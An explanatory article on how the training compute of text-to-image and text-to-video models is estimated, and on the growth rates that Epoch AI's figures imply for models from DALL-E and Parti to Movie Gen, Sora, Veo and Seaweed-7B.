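# Growth in the training compute of image and video generation models

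## How the training compute of an image or video generator is estimated

Image and video generators are AI models that turn a written description into a picture or a clip. OpenAI announced DALL-E, an influential early image generator, in January 2021, and systems such as Google's Veo now do the same for video. The computation used to train these models has grown a great deal since 2021, but no single growth rate fits all of them. Many developers publish no figure, outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or much more, and the rate depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the main public database of such figures, publishes no growth rate for image and video generators as a group, so anyone who wants one has to calculate it from the individual entries.

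Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, with a slash, measures the speed of a chip. Some researchers report multiply-adds, which combine a multiplication and an addition. *Estimation*, the methods section of Epoch AI's documentation, counts each multiply-add as two FLOP, so overlooking the conversion halves the result. For example, the published figure for one pass through DiT, an image generator that many later ones copy, is 119 billion multiply-adds, which *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) converts to 238 billion FLOP.

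Training compute is also used to classify models under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10²³ FLOP helps to identify a general-purpose AI model if the model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

### How a generator works

Most current generators have three parts. A text encoder, often a pretrained language model, turns the prompt into numbers. A second network compresses images or videos into a smaller grid, which the system cuts into tokens. The main network processes these tokens as a sequence and learns to produce them. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Adobe. That generator's compressor shrinks a video fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width, and the compressor and text encoder stay frozen while the main network trains.

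Chimera is a diffusion model. Training mixes a picture's clean tokens with random noise in a random proportion, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise back to the picture. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows those predictions in small steps. The other family of generators, which includes DALL-E and Google's Parti, predicts a picture one token at a time, like a language model.

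An estimate of training compute should not include the number of steps a diffusion model takes to generate a picture. The model may need 50 steps to make one picture, but each time a picture is shown in training, the model processes it at a single noise level, with one forward and one backward pass. The estimate should also exclude the extra computation for guidance, a technique that makes generated pictures follow the prompt more closely. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) counts double for guidance when measuring the resources needed to run Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, but this doubling does not apply to training.

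### Chip time and operation counts

If the developer says what hardware it used and for how long, the estimate is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips wait for memory and for each other, so large runs typically reach only 30–50%.

Epoch AI works this through for ImageGPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI that completes pictures pixel by pixel and takes no text prompt. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip over 2,500 days. The chip's peak speed is 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

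2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Two of those inputs are assumptions. OpenAI did not state the number format, and the 30% utilization is a guess based on comparable runs; at 50%, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². Such guesses are usual, since only 63 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's *Records*, a November 2026 guide to the database's fields, have an entry for the preferred measure of utilization.

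The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same formula to an unnamed diffusion model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its developer reported using 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At a peak of 300 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilization, that gives about 10²³ FLOP, or about 13 times the ImageGPT figure.

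The other method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model's design requires:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which adjusts the parameters, takes four. Training tokens include repeats, so a dataset that the network goes through three times counts three times.

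Epoch AI prefers operation counting where the information allows it, because it doesn't require a guess about utilization. The two methods agree well when a model is well documented. For Meta's language model Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10²³ from parameters and tokens. Such agreement is harder to get for image and video generators. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating training compute, and image and video models use several such architectures.

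### Where diffusion models depart from the simple formula

The first thing to check is the unit of data, because the formula always needs tokens. Dataset sizes are counted in tokens for text, pictures for image models and clips for video models (Our World in Data, *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). The largest model in *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Luma AI of how image generators scale, has 1.97 billion parameters and saw 770 million pictures, counting repeats, at 1,024 tokens each. That makes 790 billion tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Putting the number of pictures into the formula instead would give 9.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a thousand times too little.

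Resolution changes the number of tokens per picture. Luma's models use one token for each square of 16 × 16 pixels, so a picture 256 pixels wide and high takes 256 tokens and one of 768 pixels takes 2,304. Developers often train on small pictures first and larger ones later. The right estimate adds up the compute for each stage, based on that stage's number of pictures and tokens per picture. If a developer gives only the total number of pictures and the final resolution, an estimate that treats every picture as full-size can be several times too high.

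Long sequences cause an error in the opposite direction. Most generators use attention, an operation in which every token is compared with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. The factor of six leaves this out. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, who estimated the training emissions of thousands of openly available models, use a separate formula for diffusion transformers. For one layer of a common design, with *n* tokens and a network *d* numbers wide, the multiply-adds in a forward pass come to

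12*nd*² + 2*n*²*d*

The simple formula includes only the first term. In a network 2,048 wide, the second term adds about 8% at 1,024 tokens, the size of Luma's pictures. Ge and colleagues count roughly 65,000 tokens in a picture of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels. At that size, the second term in the same network is more than five times the first, so the simple formula would give less than a sixth of the operations. Long videos raise the same problem. Chickering and colleagues report a milder version in their own models, whose true operation counts exceed the simple estimate by a factor that varies with model size.

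Some newer designs need other corrections. Most layers of Chimera use a form of attention whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so the term that grows with the square of that number matters far less. Chimera also activates only 2 billion of its 11 billion parameters for any one token, so the estimate should count only those 2 billion.

Estimates differ in whether they count the compute used to train pretrained components, such as text encoders. Epoch AI includes it in a model's total. Chickering and colleagues leave out their text encoder, a language model with 4 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest generator it is used with. Developers train language models of that size on trillions of tokens, and a single trillion would take 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than double the compute used to train the generator itself. Published figures for the same system can therefore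 differ by a factor of several, and a growth rate based on figures that mix the two conventions partly reflects that difference. Google's Imagen, which uses a large pretrained text encoder, is a well-known example of a system whose total depends on this choice.

If a developer reveals only the number of parameters, researchers can estimate the amount of training data from a typical ratio of tokens to parameters. Chickering and colleagues found that image generators perform best for a given amount of compute at around 200 tokens per parameter, and that this ratio rises with resolution, from about 165 at 256 pixels to 247 at 768. Using the rule of thumb for language models, about 20 tokens per parameter, would underestimate the compute by a factor of about ten.

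### What is in Epoch AI's database

In November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, of which 1,429, or 38%, had a figure for training compute. Epoch AI's *Downloads* page recommends a smaller set for analysis, the notable models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page calls a model notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations (the database's front page still gives an older bar of 1,000)
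- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised test or by other convincing evidence
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $500 million, a new model would have to cost at least $5 million to qualify this way. The most expensive model can be of any kind, so spending on language models can leave an image generator below the threshold even if generators get no cheaper. Recent papers also have not had time to gather 5,000 citations. Both conditions make it harder for new, inexpensive generators to enter the set than for old ones, which could bias the estimated growth in compute upwards.

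Each record has a confidence grade that corresponds to a 90% interval around the compute estimate. The interval extends by a factor of about 3 in either direction for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a technical paper that states how many chips were used and for how many days supports a Confident estimate, and a detailed leak supports a Likely one. Speculative estimates may be based on little more than the compute of models with similar abilities.

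Identifying the generators in the table takes some manual work. Epoch AI labels every model with one or more domains, such as "Image generation", "Video" or "Language", and describes these tags as fairly high-level. "Video" covers both models that make video and models that only interpret it. VideoMAE V2, for example, was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of clips so that it could later recognise what happens in a video. It does not generate clips from text, so it does not belong on a chart of generators. The more specific "Task" field helps to identify such cases. Models that produce both text and images carry several tags, and whether to include them is a separate decision.

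### From single figures to a growth rate

The growth rate is the factor by which training compute multiplies each year:

growth rate = (later compute ÷ earlier compute)^(1 ÷ years between them)

A hundredfold increase over four years is 100^(1/4), or about 3.2x per year. Errors in the two figures matter less as the gap between them widens, but they still affect the calculated rate. If both figures are graded Confident and the true values lie at opposite ends of their intervals, the true rate in this example could be as low as 1.8x or as high as 5.5x per year. If both are graded Speculative, compute could have fallen by more than 40% per year or grown by nearly 18x per year.

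The formula compares two models, and the choice of the pair can decide the result. One alternative is to follow the disclosed record, the largest training compute so far among models with a numerical estimate, and fit a line through the models that set it. Another is a regression on all models, which fits a line (on a logarithmic scale) through every point, large or small. The record tracks the biggest spenders, while the regression describes a typical model in the set. Five imaginary generators show how far the methods can part:

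| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Sets the record? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²² | yes |
| 1 | 10²³ | yes |
| 2 | 2 × 10²² | no |
| 3 | 4 × 10²² | no |
| 4 | 10²⁴ | yes |

Compute grows 3.2x per year from the first model to the last. The line through the record-setting models gives 2.9x, and the regression on all five models gives 2.3x. Comparing the last model with the one from year 1 gives 2.2x.

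If the developer of the last model publishes nothing and nobody can estimate its compute, the model drops out of the fit. The growth rate fitted to the remaining four falls to 1.3x per year and the record stays at its year 1 level, even though the developers trained the same models as before. Random gaps would only make a trend less precise, but gaps among the newest and largest models flatten it. Large models often lack figures. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted 127 models known to exceed 10²³ FLOP and another 94 that probably did but had no confirmed number.

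Where Wang and colleagues could not calculate a model's compute, they used the average for its category. That is reasonable for a total over thousands of models, but it would understate the compute of the largest models in a trend. For language models without published details, Epoch AI can sometimes infer compute from test scores. Image and video models have no comparable standard tests, so when Epoch AI looked for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it judged whether each leading service might exceed that threshold from users' preferences and the developer's computing resources. This method can identify a model as probably very large, but it does not produce a compute estimate for the growth formula.

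## Image generators since DALL-E

The largest training compute on record for an image generator rose about tenfold between January 2021 and June 2022, and the public figures show no increase since. Epoch AI lists estimates for 428 notable models published from 2010 to September 2025. Among them are these eight systems that turn text into pictures:

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to DALL-E |
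|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | OpenAI | January 2021 | 4.7 × 10²² | 1.0 |
| CogView | Tsinghua University, Alibaba | May 2021 | 2.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| Make-A-Scene | Meta | March 2022 | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 0.1 |
| DALL·E 2 | OpenAI | April 2022 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 7.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | Runway, LMU Munich, Heidelberg University | April 2022 | 5.0 × 10²² | 1.1 |
| Imagen | Google | May 2022 | 1.5 × 10²² | 0.3 |
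| Parti | Google | June 2022 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 10.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Stability AI | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10²² | 1.1 |

The growth rates below are new calculations from Epoch AI's dates and figures.

The record for disclosed training compute rose twice after DALL-E, first with DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and then with Parti eleven weeks later. Compute grew 5.1x per year from DALL-E to Parti. No later image-only model in the data exceeds Parti. Stable Diffusion 3, which came out 20 months after Parti, used a tenth of Parti's compute and only 6% more than DALL-E. The growth rate from DALL-E to Stable Diffusion 3 is therefore 1.0x per year, which means almost no growth. Only DALL·E 2 and Parti exceed 10²³ FLOP, the level the European Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model.

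The 5.1x rate covers less than 18 months, so it is sensitive to errors in the two compute figures. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of 225 models that appears to be an early 2025 copy of Epoch AI's data, gives a lower figure for Parti of 3.96 × 10²³ FLOP, which reduces the rate to 4.3x per year. The table's notes derive this figure from Parti's design, which has 16 layers for reading the prompt and 64 for producing an image of 1,024 tokens, but leave out the networks that convert images into tokens and back. If the figures for DALL-E and Parti were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the true rate could be as low as 1.1x or as high as 23x per year.

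A regression on all eight systems is no more conclusive. It gives growth of 1.2x per year, with a 90% interval from 0.3x to 4.2x. Adding one more text-to-image model, Nvidia's eDiff-I from November 2022, changes the estimate to a decline of about a third per year. Epoch AI lists eDiff-I at 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than an eight-hundredth of DALL-E's figure and so low that it may be an error or a partial count. A regression on all 17 image-only models since DALL-E also gives a decline of about a third per year, with an interval from a fall of almost 90% to growth of 3.3x. Many of the extra models are small research projects that generate faces or fixed categories of objects and take no written prompt.

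The data also become very sparse. Between April 2023 and September 2025, Stable Diffusion 3 is the only image-only model that Epoch AI lists with a compute figure. The list has no figure for OpenAI's DALL·E 3 or for any model from Midjourney, a popular commercial image service. The flat record after 2022 is therefore based on only one new model, and someone could have trained a larger one.

### Imagen's text encoder

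Imagen's training compute figure looks too low for a system of its kind. Saharia, Chan and colleagues took its text encoder from Google's T5 family of language models and kept it frozen while they trained the rest of Imagen (*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*). Making the encoder bigger improved the pictures more than making the diffusion model bigger.

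Epoch AI estimates that Imagen took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than half its estimate of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for T5-11B, the largest model in the original T5 family. Imagen uses only T5's encoder, which reads text, and not its decoder, which writes it. But even half of T5-11B's compute would be 1.65 × 10²² FLOP, more than the estimate for all of Imagen. The Imagen figure therefore almost certainly leaves out the encoder's training, although Epoch AI's general rule is to include pretrained components.

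Adding all of T5-11B's training compute would triple Imagen's figure to 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly level with DALL-E's. The record would not change, because Parti used ten times as much.

Whether the compute figure includes text encoders matters more for Stable Diffusion 3, because the growth rate from DALL-E is calculated using that figure. Its successor, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, processes prompts with encoders from the T5 and CLIP families, according to *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Epoch AI's figures for T5-11B and CLIP add up to 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, nearly as much as its figure for Stable Diffusion 3. If Stable Diffusion 3 uses similar encoders and its figure omits them, including them would almost double its total. The growth rate from DALL-E to Stable Diffusion 3 would then be 1.2x per year instead of 1.0x,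 still far below the rate to Parti.

### Language models with an image tag

Epoch AI's data lists two models tagged "Image generation" with far more training compute than Parti. They are Amazon Titan, from September 2023, at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both are also tagged "Language". Growth from DALL-E is 5.5x per year if the calculation ends at Titan and 8.8x per year if it ends at GPT-4 Turbo.

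Neither the Titan figure nor the GPT-4 Turbo figure measures the training compute of an image generator. Amazon sold both text models and an image generator under the Titan name, and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is typical of a large language model of 2023. Anthropic's Claude 2, for example, is at 3.9 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4 Turbo's compute only from scores on language tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI's image generator at the time was DALL·E 3, a separate model.

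The tags are also inconsistent. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, can generate images itself, but Epoch AI tags it for language, vision and audio and not for image generation. A filter on the image generation tag therefore keeps GPT-4 Turbo and drops GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o would change the growth rate from 8.8x to 7.4x per year.

GPT-4o has no separate compute figure for images because it had no separate training run for them. OpenAI says it trained "a single new model end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", so the same parameters were trained on both text and images. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers all of this training. Google's Gemini models were also trained on a mix of data, including web pages, books, code, images, audio and video. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is likewise a single total.

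A rough split is possible if the developer publishes the mix of training data. Meta did so for Chameleon, a 2024 model that handles text and images as one sequence of tokens. The notes in *Compute-intensive models* break its data down as follows:

- 2.9 trillion tokens of plain text
- 1.5 trillion tokens of captioned pictures, of which 1.43 trillion are image tokens
- 0.4 trillion tokens of web pages that mix text and pictures.

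If image tokens are as common in those web pages as in a similar public collection, they make up about three quarters of the pages' tokens and 36% of all training tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon took about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so images account for roughly 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than DALL-E's training compute but less than a quarter of Parti's.

This number is still hard to compare with the figure for an image-only model. Chameleon was trained on the same image tokens both to interpret pictures and to generate them, and it learned what the words in a prompt mean from text, which the split assigns to language. OpenAI and Google have not published the training mix for GPT-4o or Gemini, so outsiders cannot make even a rough split for those models.

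### Has any newer image model passed Parti?

Epoch AI's list omits several prominent image models from the second half of 2025: Qwen-Image and Z-Image from Alibaba, HunyuanImage 3.0 from Tencent, and FLUX.2 from Black Forest Labs. It is unclear whether any of them used more compute than Parti, but a training run of that size is no longer difficult. A model with 8 billion parameters, the size of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, would exceed Parti's training compute after about 10.6 trillion tokens. At 1,024 tokens per picture, that is a little over 10 billion pictures, counting repeats.

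Parti's training compute equals about 360,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100, assuming 40% utilization, or 15 days on a cluster of 1,000. xAI trained its language model Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s, which could repeat Parti's training in under four hours at the same utilization. The largest developers have therefore had the hardware to exceed Parti's training compute for years, and at least one of them has probably done so without publishing the figure.

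A search by Epoch AI gives some evidence of how far later image generators could have exceeded Parti's training compute. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had found no image generator that it believed was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are both on its list of models above that level, but as language models.) It used Stable Diffusion 3 as its reference for picture quality, and assumed that a model released within a year of it that performed worse had probably used less compute. Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025, even though its developer probably lacked the resources for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

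The judgement is plausible, but the quality comparison only weakly supports it, because a larger training run can produce worse pictures. In side-by-side tests by Imagen's developers, human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL·E 2, even though DALL·E 2 had used 23 times as much compute by Epoch AI's figures, or seven times as much if T5-11B's compute is counted as part of Imagen's. Recraft's budget also doesn't show how much Google or OpenAI can spend on an image model.

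If the judgement is right, the true record for image-only models in mid-2025 was between Parti's 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP and 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentyfold range. Growth from DALL-E to mid-2025 would then be between 1.7x and 3.3x per year, and even the upper limit is well below the 5.1x per year from DALL-E to Parti. Undisclosed training runs could account for a good deal of growth after 2022, but not enough to keep up the earlier pace. If DALL-E's true compute was a third of the estimate, both limits would rise, the upper one to 4.2x.

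### Better pictures and undisclosed compute

AI-generated images have become much more convincing, while the disclosed record for training compute has not changed. Emberson and Das (2026) report in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults recognise AI-generated images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the rate is 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

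The survey cannot show whether image generators improved without more training compute, because the compute is unknown for both the early and the recent models. Epoch AI has no figure for early Midjourney models or for any image-only model released since 2025. If the recent models used the same compute as the early ones, all of the improvement must have come from other sources, such as better training data or more efficient designs. If they used a hundred times as much, compute could explain most of the improvement, and people would find the pictures just as hard to recognise.

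The detection rate is also a limited measure of progress. It measures how real a picture looks, but not whether it matches the prompt, and it can hardly fall further once people are guessing. Results from different studies are also not directly comparable. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online quiz with more than 12,500 participants and found a success rate of 62%. That is between the two rates from Emberson and Das, but the participants and pictures were different, so it can't be treated as a halfway point in the decline.

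## Video generators from Movie Gen to Veo

Movie Gen Video, which Meta announced in October 2024, has the largest disclosed training compute of any image or video generator. Epoch AI lists it at 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times Parti's figure, and has no figure for any newer generator. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but this is a judgement without a numerical estimate. The growth rate for video depends heavily on whether that judgement is right.

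### Why a clip costs more than a picture

In *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta describes a diffusion model with 30 billion parameters that generates clips of up to 16 seconds. The longest clips in its training data have 256 frames of 768 × 768 pixels, or the same area in another shape. A compressor shrinks each clip eightfold in time, height and width, which leaves a grid of 32 × 96 × 96. Each token then covers a 2 × 2 square of one compressed frame:

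32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens

A still picture of the same size has 2,304 tokens. The clip has 32 times as many, but it takes about 75 times as much compute to train on. The difference comes from attention. Movie Gen Video has 48 layers, each 6,144 numbers wide, so for a sequence of *n* tokens the training compute per token is roughly

6 × 30 × 10⁹ + 12 × 48 × 6,144 × *n*

The first term is 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, regardless of sequence length. The second term adds less than 5% for a picture, but for a full-length clip it adds 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, more than the first term. Attention is about twice as fast in language models, by Meta's estimate, because they compare each token only with earlier ones, while Movie Gen Video also compares it with later ones.

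By the same formula, doubling the length of a clip would multiply the compute by 3.2, and doubling both its height and its width would multiply it by 11. Meta avoided the second increase by generating video at 768 pixels and training a separate model with 7 billion parameters to enlarge the result. If Meta's compressor shrank clips only fourfold in time, as Chimera's does, each clip would have twice as many tokens and need 3.2 times the compute.

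Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, tested this kind of growth on Wan2.1, an openly available video model from Alibaba. They varied the number of frames from 4 to 100 and the resolution from 256 × 256 to 3,520 × 1,980 pixels, and timed the model on a single H100. Generation time grew with the square of the number of frames, as their operation counts predicted. The predictions were off by an average of about 10% for frames and 14% for resolution. They measured generation, but training runs clips through the same network, so training compute should grow similarly.

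### How much compute Movie Gen Video took

Meta trained the model in three main stages and published the number of samples for each. The compute figures in this table are new calculations from those numbers, and assume that every clip had the maximum length:

| Stage | Samples seen | Tokens per sample | FLOP without attention term | FLOP with attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.9 × 10²³ | 0.9 × 10²³ |
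| Clips, 256 pixels | 395 million | 8,192 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| Clips, 768 pixels | 74 million | 73,728 | 9.8 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | | 1.65 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

The order of the stages saved compute. Meta's researchers found that a model trained on pictures and clips together from the start produced noticeably worse results for the same number of chip-hours. They therefore began with small pictures on 1,536 H100 chips, moved to small clips on 3,072 and then 6,144 chips, and left the large clips until last. The last stage accounts for about 16% of the clips the model saw, counting repeats, but three quarters of the compute. (Both video stages also included one picture for every ten clips, too few to affect the total.)

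The true total is probably below 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because many of the clips were shorter. Clips of four to eight seconds have half as many tokens as the longest ones. If every clip had been that short, the total including attention would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Epoch AI's figure of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is within the possible range.

Text encoders make less difference to total training compute here than they do for Imagen or Stable Diffusion 3. Movie Gen Video uses three, and Epoch AI's figure for one of them, Google's UL2, is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Movie Gen Video.

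### A conflicting figure

Epoch AI's page about models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts Movie Gen's training compute "slightly under" that threshold, which is about six times the figure in Epoch's table. Both figures cannot be right for the same training run, and the training stages Meta published support the lower one. The compute for those stages adds up to only a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if attention is included and every clip is assumed to be full length.

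The hardware alone does not show how much compute the training used. An H100 peaks at 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so at 35% utilization 6,144 of them perform about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP a day. At that rate, 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 9 days, 3.2 × 10²⁴ would take 17 and 10²⁵ would take 54. Meta could have run its cluster for any of these periods, but a 54-day run would fit the published stages only if utilization had been about 11%, far below the usual range.

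Later training cannot explain the gap either. Meta finished the model by fine-tuning it on a small set of hand-picked clips, using 512 H100s. At 35% utilization, those chips would need more than a year to perform the missing 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The captions are one possible explanation. Meta adapted two versions of its language model Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to caption the training clips. Adding Epoch AI's figure for Llama 3-70B, 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to 1.6 × 10²⁴ gives 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is indeed slightly under 10²⁵. This may be a coincidence. Either way, a captioning model is not part of the generator, so its training compute does not belong in the total.

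### Growth between two points

Ten models in Epoch AI's table carry the "Video" tag, but only two of them generate video from text. The other is NÜWA, which Microsoft Research and Peking University published in November 2021 and which also makes pictures. Its training compute was 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. From NÜWA to Movie Gen Video, compute grew 6.6x per year. (All the growth rates here are new calculations.)

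A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it doesn't show how much individual models vary around the trend. If both figures were off by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the true growth rate could be as low as 3.1x or as high as 14x per year. Using 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Movie Gen Video gives 8.4x per year, and using 10²⁵ gives 12.5x.

The growth rate also depends on the starting point. NÜWA came out more than ten months after DALL-E but was trained with less than a sixth of the compute, so part of the growth since NÜWA comes from developers raising video models to the compute they were already using for image models. Growth to Movie Gen Video is 2.6x per year when measured from DALL-E and 1.6x per year when measured from Parti. These slower rates are a better guide to how much more compute developers were willing to use to train an image or video generator.

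Commercial services are unlikely to provide more data points. Epoch AI notes that proprietary models such as Runway's video generator Gen-2 typically come without training details. In the same analysis, only 7 of 81 models above 10²³ FLOP were trained without any language data.

### Did Sora and Veo exceed 10²⁵ FLOP?

Epoch AI compares other video generators with Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP. As with image generators, it assumes that when two models were released within a year of each other, the worse one probably used less compute. According to Epoch AI, Sora and Veo 2 performed better than Movie Gen in user preference tests and on leaderboards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had more computing resources. Epoch AI concludes that both models probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. It reaches the same conclusion about Veo 3 for the same reasons, and grades all three judgements "Speculative".

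The conflict over Movie Gen's compute weakens this case considerably. If Movie Gen had used almost 10²⁵ FLOP, a slightly larger training run would have crossed the threshold. If it used 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Sora and Veo 2 needed more than three times as much to cross it, or more than six times as much if Movie Gen used 1.6 × 10²⁴. Better videos do not show that the difference was that large, and the assumption about worse models does not imply that a better model used more compute.

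It is also uncertain whether Sora was better. Meta asked human raters to compare Movie Gen Video with its competitors. Against Sora, Movie Gen Video's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 8.2 percentage points on overall quality, with a standard deviation of about 5. Meta could use only Sora clips that OpenAI had chosen to publish, so for each prompt its researchers picked the best of five clips from their own model. Meta had an interest in the result, and the lead is small enough to be chance. OpenAI released a newer version, Sora Turbo, two months later, which may have done better on the leaderboards. Still, Meta's test does not support the claim that Sora was ahead.

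Meta's result for Kling 1.5, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, also complicates the argument. Movie Gen Video led Kling by only 3.9 points, which Meta counts as a tie. Its leads over Sora and Kling are not strictly comparable, because Meta could run its own prompts on Kling but had to rely on published clips for Sora. But they give no reason to rank Sora above Kling. Epoch AI nevertheless believes that Sora's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and that Kling's did not, although it cannot rule out that Kling's did. It takes the same view of ByteDance's video model, Seedance, as it does of Kling. Epoch AI's judgments therefore depend in large part on the developers' computing resources.

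Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $16 million, or 0.3% of that sum. OpenAI could easily have afforded a run of that size for Sora, but its budget is equally consistent with a run a tenth as large. Meta, for comparison, used less than a tenth as much compute for Movie Gen as it had used a few months earlier for the language model Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

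In the same analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that Sora Turbo took 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true figure is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. The 10²⁵ threshold is the midpoint of this range on a logarithmic scale. If the uncertainty is symmetrical, the chance that Sora Turbo exceeded the threshold is about even, which is lower than "likely" implies.

### Better videos without more compute

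More training improved Movie Gen Video, but by very uneven amounts. In the last training stage, raters preferred the model after 15,600 steps to the model after 10,200 by 16 points. The extra steps took at most 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Between 26,400 and 37,000 steps, Meta used up to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model gained 0.4 points. It would be very hard to infer a difference in compute from a difference in quality, even within this one training run.

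Other changes had effects at least as large as the gap between Movie Gen Video and Sora:

| Change | Net preference for overall quality (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hand-picked clips | 34.7 |
| A design based on Llama 3 instead of DiT | 18.6 |
| A newer training objective (flow matching) instead of standard diffusion | 16.5 |

The last two results come from tests on a smaller, 5-billion-parameter version, in which Meta kept everything else the same. The benefits might be smaller at full size. Fine-tuning takes some extra compute, but Meta used a small dataset and a twelfth of the chips. OpenAI and Google could have beaten Movie Gen Video through choices like these without a larger training run.

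Better data can have a similar effect. In *Data-Juicer Sandbox*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted training clips with automatic filters and trained small models on equal amounts of data from each group. They then combined the filters that worked best and used the selected data to train a different video model. That model ranked first on the leaderboard for VBench, a widely used set of automatic tests, ahead of Runway's commercial Gen-3. A high leaderboard rank is therefore weak evidence of a large training run. It also does not guarantee that people will prefer the videos, and Meta found that some older automatic measures did not match human ratings at all.

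Veo 2 and Veo 3 plausibly used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and Sora is about as likely as not to have done so. Google's later models may well have used several times as much compute as Movie Gen Video, but no public information rules out a smaller training run with better data.

### Seaweed-7B and the range of possible growth rates

A newer model with enough published detail for an estimate is Seaweed-7B, which ByteDance described in April 2025. According to *Seaweed-7B* (2025), the company trained this model of about 7 billion parameters from scratch in 665,000 H100-hours, the equivalent of 1,000 chips running for 27.7 days. At 35% utilization, that comes to

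665,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 ≈ 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The result would be 7.1 × 10²³ at 30% utilization and 1.2 × 10²⁴ at 50%. An estimate from chip-hours includes attention compute, so it is best compared with the Movie Gen total that also includes it. Seaweed-7B came out six months after Movie Gen but used about a quarter of that total, which is still probably more than Parti used.

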